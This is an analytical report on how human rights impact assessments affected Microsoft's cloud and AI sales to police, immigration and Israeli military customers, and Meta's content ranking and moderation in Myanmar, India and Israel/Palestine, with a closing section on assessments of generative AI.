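Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI to American police departments and immigration agencies, and to Israel's Ministry of Defense. In June 2023 it published the law firm Foley Hoag's human rights impact assessment of the American sales. The 51-page report gives the assessors' reasoning as well as their advice, so outsiders don't have to rely on a summary, as with Google's Celebrity Recognition, or on leaks, as with Project Nimbus. It doesn't cover military customers, because Microsoft wanted them left out. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off the Israeli ministry's access to some services after The Guardian reported that an intelligence unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

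### Facial recognition refusals before the assessment

In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a conference at Stanford University that the company had turned down two facial recognition sales on human rights grounds. According to Claims Journal, a California law enforcement agency wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft concluded that the software would lead officers to hold innocent women and minorities more often, because its training pictures were mostly of white people and men. The other buyer wanted to use the software with cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, an American group that rates political liberty, classed as not free. Microsoft did supply the software to an American prison, where it expected the use to be limited and to improve safety.

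Both refused sales count as "blocked". Smith named neither customer, and a Microsoft spokesman later declined to name them, so the only evidence is Smith's own account. Microsoft had done an HRIA of its AI technology in 2018, which may have influenced him, but no public evidence connects it with either decision.

Microsoft later barred all US police departments from using the facial recognition service in Azure, its cloud platform. This is Microsoft's firmest restriction on police customers, and it was already in place when Foley Hoag's assessors reported, because they quote it from Azure's terms. The outcome is "restricted", but it can't be credited to the 2023 HRIA. Despite the ban, police can still use Azure's other AI services. They can also take still images from Aware, a Microsoft dashboard for police and other customers, and run them through facial recognition software elsewhere.

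Microsoft may also exclude facial recognition, or all police customers, from data centres in countries with poor human rights records. Microsoft's *Operating datacenters in countries or regions with human rights challenges* describes studying the likely effects before the company expands into a new country, then typically excluding certain services, technologies or types of customer. This would be a good example of due diligence restricting a deployment, but Microsoft names no country where it has done so, so the level is "promised only".

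Some investors want more detail. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (Ekō, Investor Advocates for Social Justice and two other groups, 2025) reports that a proposal for an HRIA of data centres in Saudi Arabia and similar countries won a third of the shareholder vote in 2024. A similar proposal won 27.48% in 2025, according to Microsoft.

### How Foley Hoag studied the police business

The HRIA began with a shareholder resolution. In June 2021 the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order that owns Microsoft shares, asked for an independent study of how the company's government contracts affected people's rights, especially those of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. Its resolution cited sales to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the New York police and the Department of Defense. Microsoft agreed that October to commission and publish a study, so the shareholders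 withdrew the resolution before the annual meeting. Microsoft had promised the report by late 2022, according to *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* by Open MIC, an advocacy group that helped draft the resolution.

Foley Hoag was well qualified, since its human rights lawyers had helped John Ruggie draft the UN Guiding Principles. Microsoft paid for the work, but *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (Gare Smith, Hart and colleagues, 2023) states that Foley Hoag kept its independence in the research, the interviews and the text.

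Between March 2022 and April 2023, the assessors read Microsoft's policies and internal documents and interviewed more than fifty people, including eleven senior executives, three former government officials, and staff of human rights, racial justice and immigrant rights groups. They mention interviews with organizations that speak for people whom the police stop or immigration officers deport, but none with those people themselves.

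They also left out military customers, although the resolution had explicitly asked about them. Microsoft's executives argued that military work had its own regulations and technical features, and that including it would make the study too broad. Many of the civil society representatives who discussed this with the assessors were disappointed. Some warned that foreign governments might use Microsoft's military products to commit atrocities, and others mentioned reports that Israeli law enforcement was using Azure. Foley Hoag therefore heard about this kind of risk at least two years before The Guardian's report, but had agreed not to investigate it.

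Foley Hoag also did not read Microsoft's contracts with particular agencies. It considered them too numerous and too sensitive, and Microsoft had announced in 2021 that the study would not review them all or lead to a general ban on government sales. The assessors could therefore suggest better contract terms in general, but they had little basis for saying whether Microsoft should end a particular contract, such as the one with ICE.

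### Azure compared with New York's police system

The assessors considered three harms: discriminatory surveillance, invasion of privacy, and discriminatory arrest and imprisonment. They then asked whether Microsoft causes these harms, contributes to them or is only directly linked to them.

ICE and Customs and Border Protection both license Azure, a general platform, but they choose the data and build or buy the applications. Microsoft told the assessors that such a platform is "inert", like bridge-building materials that a city can put to good or bad use. The assessors largely agreed. In their view, Microsoft neither causes nor contributes to harm by merely licensing Azure, and could at most be directly linked to that harm.

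Even on direct linkage, the assessors saw good arguments on both sides. Police agencies couldn't build such powerful tools themselves, so some kinds of surveillance would be impossible without a supplier like Microsoft. But Microsoft could also be compared to a company that sells building materials, which doesn't decide whether its customer builds a warehouse or a detention camp. The assessors left the question open and advised Microsoft to reduce the harm anyway.

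The assessors took the same approach to apps that other developers build on Azure, including Coptivity, an AI assistant that lets a police officer ask aloud for a driver's criminal and mental health background. Staff from the San Diego County Sheriff's Department created it through a Microsoft hackathon in 2018, using Microsoft's AI tools, and Microsoft promoted it in a blog post and a video. The assessors still grouped it with apps for which Microsoft was "simply providing a platform".

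The assessors judged New York's Domain Awareness System more strictly. Microsoft and the New York police developed it together in 2012, and the police were to receive 30% of the revenue from sales to other customers. The system combines live camera feeds, licence plate records, gunshot sensors, emergency calls and arrest histories. The assessors concluded that Microsoft would be directly linked to any systematic abuses the system enabled, because it had helped make a specific product for a specific customer. They did not think Microsoft contributed to such abuses, but called the question "a close one".

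The assessors compared Microsoft's role with two examples from the United Nations guide. A company that maintains a detention camp where inmates suffer inhumane treatment may be contributing to the harm. A bank is directly linked to harm if it lends to a business that evicts communities in breach of agreed standards. The assessors thought a police system intended for public safety was closer to the bank's loan.

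This comparison is weak because the bank in the example had standards that its borrower could breach. The assessors hadn't read Microsoft's contract with the New York police, so they couldn't know whether it contained such standards. They found no mention of international human rights standards in Microsoft's general terms, only broader rules such as a ban on violating the rights of others.

Open MIC's main criticism is that the assessors ignored guidance from the B-Tech Project, which the UN human rights office launched in 2019 to apply the Guiding Principles to technology. Under that guidance, a company can contribute to harm through the way customers use its products. Relevant factors include whether the company made the harm possible or encouraged it, and whether it should have known about the risk but did nothing. Open MIC also objects to comparing cloud and AI services with building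 materials, arguing that technology companies' business models create risks of their own.

Open MIC had helped write the resolution and probably hoped for a tougher finding, but its criticism is mostly sound. The assessors quoted a similar test from Ruggie, who asked whether a company had "enabled, encouraged, or motivated" the harm. They ruled out encouraging and motivating, then treated enabling as a sign of direct linkage without explaining why it didn't amount to contributing. If they had found that Microsoft contributed, it would have been expected under the Guiding Principles to help repair any actual harm from the New York system. Instead, they suggested that Microsoft "might consider" doing so.

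### The 23 recommendations and what followed

Most of Foley Hoag's 23 recommendations concerned policies, training and consultation, and the assessors usually wrote that Microsoft "should consider" them. Several came closer to affecting what Microsoft sells and on what terms:

- mention the company's Global Human Rights Statement in contracts with government agencies
- train agencies that do high-risk work before supplying them with a product
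- oversee outside developers whose apps government customers use
- find ways to prevent harmful uses of new technologies such as generative AI
- assess the effects of sales to military agencies.

None of the 23 recommendations was for Microsoft to stop selling a product or drop a customer. For cases where Microsoft learned that an agency was abusing a product but wanted to keep the agency as a customer, the assessors advised it to consult experts and train the agency's staff. They thought other suppliers, perhaps less careful ones, would replace Microsoft if it left. Microsoft also believed it would have more influence over an agency if it remained the agency's supplier.

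There is no public evidence that the HRIA changed any police product or contract, so the level is "no change found". Microsoft had built a similar system for the police in Washington, D.C., but it was already out of use when Foley Hoag reported. Microsoft's business with immigration enforcement has apparently grown. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, cites reports that ICE tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. Ekō and colleagues found no public confirmation by autumn 2025 that Microsoft had done the recommended study of military customers.

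Microsoft eventually did something very close to one recommendation. Foley Hoag had suggested adding human rights options to the online form that employees use to report misconduct, and in November 2025 Microsoft added a section for concerns about how it develops and deploys technology. But it presented this as a response to the Israeli case and didn't mention the HRIA.

Foley Hoag had also found that Microsoft had few standard procedures for identifying human rights risks. A small central team relied on front-line staff to report problems, and this arrangement failed in Israel.

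### The May 2025 review and The Guardian's report

In early 2025, The Guardian and the Associated Press reported that Israel's military had relied on Microsoft's technology during the war in Gaza. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts. On 15 May, after interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did in government clouds run by other suppliers.

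On 6 August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to Ekō and colleagues, the archive contained roughly 200 million hours of calls from Gaza and the West Bank, and the unit kept it partly in data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland. Sources in the unit said it had used the recordings to plan airstrikes and justify arrests, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB).

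Access Now and several other rights groups say in their *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* that Microsoft reached an agreement with Unit 8200 in November 2021, and that its engineers helped build a separate, secure area of Azure for the unit. Shareholders would have voted that same month on the resolution about government customers, including military ones, if Microsoft hadn't promised them an HRIA.

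Nine days after The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate and promised to publish the factual findings. On 25 September, Brad Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that evidence supported parts of the report. The evidence included information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled some services for a unit within the ministry.

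### What the investigators could not see

The investigators couldn't look at what the ministry had stored because Microsoft considers customers' content private. Covington and its technical consultants instead worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which could show how much storage the ministry was using. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

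But customer privacy doesn't fully explain why the May review found nothing. Within six weeks, Covington found evidence in Microsoft's own business records, which the company could have examined in the spring. Ekō and colleagues point out that The Guardian had also used internal Microsoft documents, along with interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

Another possible reason, according to IHRB, is that staff in Israel concealed information from the May review. Senior executives had to consider this possibility, and some engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence. IHRB also says that the head of Microsoft Israel and other senior staff have since left, and that the subsidiary now reports to Microsoft France.

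Ekō and colleagues question Covington's independence because the firm has long worked for Microsoft and Smith was once a partner there. There is little reason to doubt what Covington found, since its evidence contradicted Microsoft's earlier statement. But its ties to Microsoft might have led it to avoid some questions. The most serious is whether the Israeli military used the recordings to choose targets in Gaza, and Microsoft has not published an answer.

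### What Microsoft disabled and what it still supplies

Microsoft has not published a list of the services it disabled. Smith described them as specified subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation, and still helps protect Israel from cyberattacks. The outcome is "restricted" because Microsoft ended some subscriptions but kept the customer.

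Much of Microsoft's remaining work for Israel is controversial. Investor Advocates for Social Justice refers to at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. Access Now and its co-signatories name several other military units that reportedly use Azure, including one that manages databases of potential airstrike targets. They also object to an app on Azure that the Israeli authorities use to manage Palestinians' work and travel permits. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the cut-off an important first step and urged Microsoft to review its business with all Israeli authorities. In August 2026, KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that campaigners were still demanding an end to the military work.

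Microsoft had sold to the ministry under its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so it could stop providing a service if the ministry's use of it broke those terms. Google reportedly gave up that option under Project Nimbus.

Unit 8200 probably kept its recordings. According to a Guardian extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Access Now and its co-signatories mention an allegation that Microsoft helped transfer the data from Europe to Israel before disabling the services. Microsoft's withdrawal may therefore have interrupted the surveillance only briefly, although it ended the company's known part in storing the calls.

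### Why Microsoft acted

No impact assessment caused the withdrawal. Microsoft's routine due diligence had allowed the arrangement to continue for almost four years, Foley Hoag had excluded military sales, and the May review had cleared the ministry. Covington's investigation mattered more because it gave Microsoft evidence from its own files, but Microsoft ordered that investigation only after The Guardian's report.

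It's also hard to tell how much Covington's evidence influenced the decision. In 2020 the firm investigated AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company in which Microsoft had invested, and found that AnyVision's technology had played no part in mass surveillance. Microsoft decided to sell its stake anyway. Concern about its reputation may be enough to make Microsoft withdraw, whatever its investigators find.

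Press reports probably had the strongest influence, but only once they became specific. The articles in January and February 2025 led to a review that found nothing. In August, The Guardian identified the military unit, the type of data and the countries where the unit stored it. Microsoft said that these "additional and precise allegations" deserved an urgent review, and acknowledged that its terms prohibited what the newspaper had described.

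Microsoft employees had been raising concerns since 2024. In August 2025, current and former employees joined activists in a protest camp at the company's headquarters, and protesters later occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four employees who had taken part in protests. IHRB concludes that outside journalism and the legal review triggered the withdrawal, not criticism from staff. IHRB seems right about the protests, which had gone on for months without ending any service. But The Guardian relied partly on Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some employees probably contributed by giving journalists information.

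European law may have added pressure. Unit 8200 had stored the recordings in the European Union, and IHRB reports that the legal risk alarmed Microsoft. According to Ekō and colleagues, the Dutch government had also said it would request further investigation. Smith didn't mention legal risk when he explained the decision to employees, but companies have good reason not to discuss possible liability in public.

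Shareholders probably had the least influence on the withdrawal. Fifty-nine filed a proposal about Microsoft's due diligence on 1 July, before The Guardian's August report, but the vote wasn't until December. They may have had more effect on what Microsoft did next. On 5 November, a month before the vote, Microsoft told employees about the new reporting section and promised a stronger review of sensitive contracts before signing them. It sent shareholders the same message in its *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) because the message concerned the subject of their proposal.

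### The follow-up plan and the shareholder votes

In June 2026, Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed since September, and Microsoft added little about them. Most of the new information was about five areas where the company planned to improve its processes.

| Area | Progress that Microsoft reported in June 2026 |
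|---|---|
| Review of national security contracts before signing | A team had examined the current process, and changes were under way |
| Employees' security clearances outside the US | Microsoft was studying how it manages them in certain countries |
| Regular reviews of acceptable use and national security policies | Staff were reconsidering what should trigger extra due diligence |
| Guidance for employees on acceptable use | Microsoft was improving its training |
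| Ways for employees to raise concerns | The new reporting section was open |

The first item could matter most, because Microsoft can still refuse a sale before it signs a contract. But it has not said who could reject one or when the new process will be ready. The work on security clearances suggests that Microsoft, like Google under Nimbus, may have had staff who couldn't tell headquarters what they knew. For now, all five areas count as "promised only", since nothing shows that any of them has changed a product or a contract.

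Investor Advocates for Social Justice argues that the June summary breaks Microsoft's promise to publish the factual findings. It also criticizes Microsoft for offering no remedy to the people affected and setting no deadlines. These criticisms are fair, but the group slightly overstates its complaint that Microsoft didn't explain the investigation's methods. The company did identify the kinds of records it used and ruled out access to customer content.

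On 5 December 2025, Microsoft shareholders voted on a proposal asking the company to report on how well its due diligence processes prevent, identify and address customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. The board replied that the company already had a robust programme and outside evaluations, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended voting against the proposal. So did the ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, which considered it an attempt to target Israel.

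The proposal won 26.34% of the vote. That was well short of a majority, but much more than the comparable proposal won at Alphabet.

The proposal has returned for Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December 2026. The version that IPJC (2026) published is again a request for a report on misuse that violates human rights or the laws of war. The lead filer is the same Catholic order whose resolution led to the Foley Hoag assessment. Its supporters now include 55 other shareholders, and together they own more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's group. Even if a majority votes in favour, the proposal would not itself require Microsoft to change what it sells to the Israeli military.

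## Meta: assessments of ranking and moderation systems already in use

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its best-known human rights assessments examined services that already used ranking software, which decides which posts each person sees, and moderation software, which looks for posts that may break the company's rules. Meta commissioned the assessments after people accused it of letting hatred spread or of silencing users who had done nothing wrong. The systems had launched long before and millions of people were using them, so the assessors could only persuade Meta to correct them, which made "modified" about the best outcome anyone could expect.

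| | Myanmar | India | Israel and Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | BSR | Foley Hoag | BSR |
| What the public got | BSR's full report, November 2018 | Meta's four-page summary, July 2022 | BSR's report of its findings, September 2022 |
| Recommendations | 29 | Not disclosed | 21 |
| Accepted | Meta gave no count | None at publication | 10 |
| Partly accepted | No count | None at publication | 4 |
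| Under study | No count | All | 6 |
| Refused | No count | None announced | 1 |

### Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, had around 20 million users in Myanmar but no staff or offices there. Local organizations had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. In 2017 Myanmar's army led a campaign of violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and a United Nations fact-finding mission later described how people had used Facebook to spread hatred of them.

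Facebook commissioned and paid for BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Between May and September 2018, the assessors read company documents, interviewed employees and consulted about 60 people, mostly during two visits to Myanmar. They concluded that Facebook had become useful to people who wanted to incite violence. Most of those they consulted thought the company's content rules were adequate but poorly enforced, and worried more about their physical safety than about Facebook deleting too much. The assessors did not judge how well Facebook's policies and processes worked in practice, which they considered outside their scope.

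BSR found that Facebook neither caused nor contributed to the violence that users incited, and was only directly linked to it. But it found that Facebook contributes to a violation of free expression when it deletes a post by mistake. This distinction is harder to defend because Facebook's News Feed ranks posts as well as storing them, so the company's software helps decide how many people see a call for violence. BSR describes the ranking, but none of its 29 main recommendations is to change it. The closest is to study how hate speech spreads and act on the results. Amnesty International (2022) later criticized Meta's first annual human rights report for also leaving out the ranking algorithms, and argued that their design risks making Meta a contributor to ethnic violence. As in Microsoft's case, the classification affects who owes the victims a remedy, and BSR did not recommend that Facebook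 provide one.

Facebook published the report on its human rights impact in Myanmar without redactions, according to *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (Allison-Hope, 2018). Facebook's reply, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), agreed that the company hadn't been doing enough before 2018. Journalists treated this as a confession. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (Opinio Juris, 2018), an article on an international law blog, suggests that Facebook's reply may have encouraged that reading, and calls the assessment itself "anodyne".

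Warofka listed many changes Facebook had made, including hiring 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages and removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. Facebook's software had begun to reduce the distribution of dehumanizing comments and posts with graphic violence until a person had checked them. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar and found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017.

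These changes qualify as "modified", but BSR probably caused few of them. The share of hate speech that Facebook found itself had already reached 52% in the second quarter, when BSR was just starting. Facebook had also announced its hiring target earlier that year. Its strongest measure, a ban on 20 military individuals and organizations, came in August, before BSR had finished. BSR treated the ban as a complication because the army might retaliate. One person told the assessors that Facebook acted only after a letter from civil society organizations attracted attention. BSR's influence is easier to see in Meta's general policies. BSR recommended a stand-alone human rights policy, which Facebook said it was "looking into", and the company adopted one in March 2021.

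### India

Meta was much less open about India, its largest market by number of users. In late 2019, according to Access Now, it commissioned an assessment from Foley Hoag, the law firm that later studied Microsoft's police business. The lawyers interviewed more than 40 activists, journalists and other members of civil society. Meta had still not published the assessment by January 2022, when rights groups sent it an open letter, APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022). The groups cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's human rights team had taken steps that could look like an attempt to narrow the study.

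That July, Meta released a four-page summary it had written itself. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Platforms In India Found Exposed To Human Rights Risks*, Meta acknowledged in the summary that its platforms could be connected to serious risks "caused by third parties", including hatred that incites hostility. Meta also disclosed that the assessment did not cover accusations of bias in content moderation. This was a large omission because Meta's top public policy executive in India had stepped down in 2020, after The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed applying the company's rules to Hindu nationalists whom staff had flagged for promoting violence.

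Meta said it was studying the recommendations. Arab News' *Facebook-owner Meta releases first human rights report* reports that Meta did not commit to carrying them out, though it had done so after other assessments. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) reports that Meta told the organization it had no plans to publish anything more.

Meta could have published Foley Hoag's recommendations without naming the people who spoke to the assessors. The risk of reprisals against them may be a good reason to withhold parts of such a study, but BSR had dealt with that risk in Myanmar by keeping identities confidential. The outcome in July 2022 was "no change found". Meta later described some follow-up in its annual report for 2022, but outsiders can't compare that work with the unpublished recommendations.

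### Israel and Palestine

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting or hiding their posts. That September the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, recommended an independent study of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta had already begun planning one. It hired BSR and asked for "rapid" human rights due diligence instead of a full HRIA so that the work could start quickly. BSR finished in April 2022, and Meta published the findings that September.

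BSR interviewed employees and affected people on all sides, and examined individual cases and internal data on what Meta had removed. But nobody knew how many Arabic or Hebrew posts broke the rules, so BSR couldn't calculate how many Meta should have removed in each language.

BSR still concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and right to non-discrimination. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and seemed to miss more harmful content in Hebrew. In one case, a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta's systems then hid #AlAqsa from searches, although people were using it for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

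BSR found no intentional bias. It attributed the unequal results partly to Meta's rules on dangerous organizations, which drew on American terrorist lists that focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Reviewers may also have received posts in Arabic dialects they didn't understand.

Meta (2022) accepted ten of BSR's 21 recommendations, accepted four in part and promised to study six. It rejected only one, which was to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Meta added in a footnote that publishing the response did not mean it agreed with any of BSR's findings.

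Meta then published three progress reports. The number of recommendations it reported as implemented rose from ten in June 2024 to 16 a year later, partly because it reclassified four that it had previously counted as closed. Meta (2025) explains in a footnote that it had completed those four by September 2022. If they are counted as implemented throughout, the total rises more steadily, with an increase from 14 to 16 in the final year.

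| Date | Done | In progress | Rejected or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| June 2024 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| June 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Meta counts a recommendation as complete even if it has carried out only part of it, so the label can overstate what it did. For example, BSR advised Meta to work out how many Arabic and Hebrew moderators it needed on standby for a crisis. Meta (2024) marked this complete and wrote that its approach remained unchanged, although it had added Hebrew moderators after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023.

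Several changes were more definite. Contractors now need approval from Meta's own staff before adding a word to a block list, and Meta reported in 2023 that it knew of no similar errors since. The company also relaxed its rules on dangerous organizations to allow more political discussion, and stopped penalizing users' accounts over some unclear references to attacks. In November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect.

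The outcome is therefore "modified", and BSR deserves more credit here than in Myanmar because several changes closely match its advice. It doesn't deserve all the credit, because it acknowledged that Meta was already working on many of the recommendations. Meta had also publicly explained the #AlAqsa error in May 2021, before it hired BSR, so it would probably have fixed the block list anyway. The Oversight Board was also pressing for some of the same changes to the rules on dangerous organizations.

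The evidence also consists mostly of Meta's own statements. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board requires Meta to prove that it has made a change the Board recommended. Nobody appears to have had the power to require such proof for BSR's recommendations.

In its final update, Meta abandoned two recommendations it had been working on. One was to tell users more precisely why a post had broken the rules. Meta had accepted this in part but set it aside for "other higher priority workstreams". The other was to measure how often posts attack particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Meta was still working on a plan to disclose how many posts it removes under its own rules at governments' request, figures it had promised the Board in 2021.

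### The Hebrew classifier

A hostile speech classifier is a program that learns from many examples people have already judged to estimate how likely a post is to contain hate speech or incitement. BSR found that in May 2021 Meta had a classifier for Arabic but no working one for Hebrew. Meta's software therefore detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate, while many Hebrew posts that broke the rules stayed up. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting.

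BSR recommended that Meta "continue work on having functioning Hebrew classifiers". The wording shows that Meta was already building one, so the idea didn't come from BSR, though the recommendation may have sped up the work. In September 2022, Meta said it had launched a Hebrew classifier that found and acted on violating content. It warned that classifiers are harder to keep accurate in less widely spoken languages because classifiers need so much data. A year later, Meta (2023) marked the recommendation "Complete", which by its own definition meant that it would publish no more updates.

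Hamas attacked Israel a few weeks later. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz, 2023), published in The Wall Street Journal on 21 October, described Meta's response. As hateful comments surged on Instagram, managers strengthened the automatic filters across the region. The comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta strengthened the filters again, but only there.

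The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) quotes the Journal's most important finding. Meta had acknowledged internally that month that it hadn't been using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the classifier to work adequately. For the Palestinian market, Meta had lowered the confidence its software needed to suppress a comment, from the usual 80% to 25%. A lower threshold catches more hostile comments but also hides more innocent ones. BSR had warned that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, so the extra mistakes would have affected the same people BSR had found Meta was already silencing.

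Meta's claim to have launched the classifier may still have been true, since the Journal's finding concerned Instagram comments and the program could have been running on Facebook or elsewhere on Instagram. But BSR had asked for a functioning classifier, and Meta did not have one for those comments. On the scale, the recommendation was at best "modified" wherever the program was running and "promised only" for Instagram comments. Meta did not indicate this difference in its progress report.

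Later evidence is mixed. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that works with Meta, told The Intercept that the classifier seemed very ineffective, and that it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew since the war began. Those reports show that harmful posts got through, but they don't show how many the classifier caught.

Internal documents from spring 2024 cast doubt on whether Meta knew how accurate its Hebrew moderation was. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reports that the company had experts regularly recheck moderation decisions in languages such as Arabic, English and Thai and score their accuracy. For some decisions in Hebrew, Meta had declared such scoring "unfeasible". A former employee blamed a shortage of reviewers who knew the language. Meta replied that it had several systems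 for measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew speakers.

*Israel and Palestine*, a statement by the free speech organization ARTICLE 19, also judged Meta's response to BSR insufficient, particularly on hostile speech in Hebrew. Meta's 2024 and 2025 updates don't mention the classifier again, so they don't show whether it ever ran on Instagram comments. Human Rights Watch (2023) found a wider pattern of Meta wrongly removing peaceful support for Palestinians and partly blamed the company's reliance on automated moderation.

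### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. It would also use automated detection mainly for serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and wait for users to report the less serious ones.

Meta was changing systems that billions of people used, so the UN Guiding Principles called for an assessment before it decided. It is not clear that Meta did one. In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticized the company for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and noted that it had published nothing about what human rights due diligence, if any, it had done beforehand. The Board asked Meta to assess the effects and report on them every six months, but its policy recommendations are not binding.

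Meta justified the changes partly by saying that it had been removing too much content, and BSR had found that to be true of Arabic posts. But BSR had also found that Meta was missing incitement, especially in Hebrew. An assessment would have had to weigh the risk that looser rules and less automated detection could ease the first problem while making the second worse. If Meta treats most hostile speech as a less serious violation, it may now use the Hebrew classifier much less.

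Meta has also made the effects harder to measure. Between June 2024 and June 2025, it gave up on tracking attacks against particular groups, saying that changes across its policies took priority. Without this tracking, Meta would struggle to show whether antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts became more common under the new rules.

Meta's annual reports have been slow to address the subject. Meta (2025) covers only 2024 and did not appear until December 2025. A footnote in the Spanish edition (Meta, 2026) says the report excludes the January changes, which it describes as a response to concerns about excessive enforcement. The report for 2025, published in August 2026 (Meta, 2026), describes the use of Meta's crisis policy in places such as Kashmir and Indonesia, and new content settings for teenagers on Instagram. These are examples of continuing due diligence, but they can't replace an assessment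 that should have come before the January announcement.

### Automating the review of product changes

Most changes to Facebook and Instagram never receive an outside assessment. Meta's own staff review them for risks to privacy and to users, and can do so before launch. In May 2025 NPR, the American public radio network, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision and a list of requirements to meet before release. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it was released.

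Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. Automating low-risk decisions would be sensible for a company that makes many trivial changes, but according to NPR, the documents showed Meta considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Users in the European Union would keep somewhat more protection, because Meta's Irish headquarters would still oversee products there.

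A team may not recognize which of its changes are risky. The people who put #AlAqsa on a block list presumably thought they were doing routine maintenance. A questionnaire would have revealed the mistake only if it had prompted someone to ask what else the word meant.

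## Generative AI products: what companies have assessed and published

Generative AI systems write text, produce images or carry out tasks on request. They are harder to assess than a tool like Celebrity Recognition because other companies can build thousands of different products on one model. Microsoft has published a summary of a human rights impact assessment of its generative AI, and BSR has published a full assessment of the industry. Both look at the technology broadly, but companies make decisions about particular products through internal reviews. Microsoft carries out thousands of these.

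### What the public can read

Most of this work is private. The consultancy BSR reports in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) that it has done more than 120 human rights assessments of technology products, governance processes and business operations, including several of generative AI products. It doesn't name those products. It cites one published assessment as an example, Foley Hoag's report on Microsoft, which wasn't about a generative product.

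| Assessment | Date | Subject | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foley Hoag for Microsoft | June 2023 | Cloud and AI sales to police and immigration agencies | Full report |
| BSR for unnamed companies | About 2023 to early 2025 | Several generative AI products | Nothing from the individual assessments |
| BSR's value chain assessment | February 2025 | The generative AI industry | Full report |
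| Microsoft's generative AI HRIA | Commissioned 2024, summary 2025 | Microsoft's development and deployment of generative AI | Executive summary |

The table does not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has published a rights assessment of its own models. People from OpenAI and Google gave BSR input on the value chain study, but this doesn't mean their own products were assessed. European regulators questioned Bard, My AI and Grok, but the assessments at issue fell under European law and are not HRIAs.

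### Microsoft's HRIA of generative AI

Microsoft commissioned this HRIA in 2024, six years after its first assessment of AI. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the assessment examined new capabilities and deployment patterns that affect the company's responsibility to respect human rights. The capabilities included autonomy (acting with little supervision) and multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text). In June 2026 Microsoft still described the public version as an executive summary, so outsiders can't compare the assessors' full advice with what the company released.

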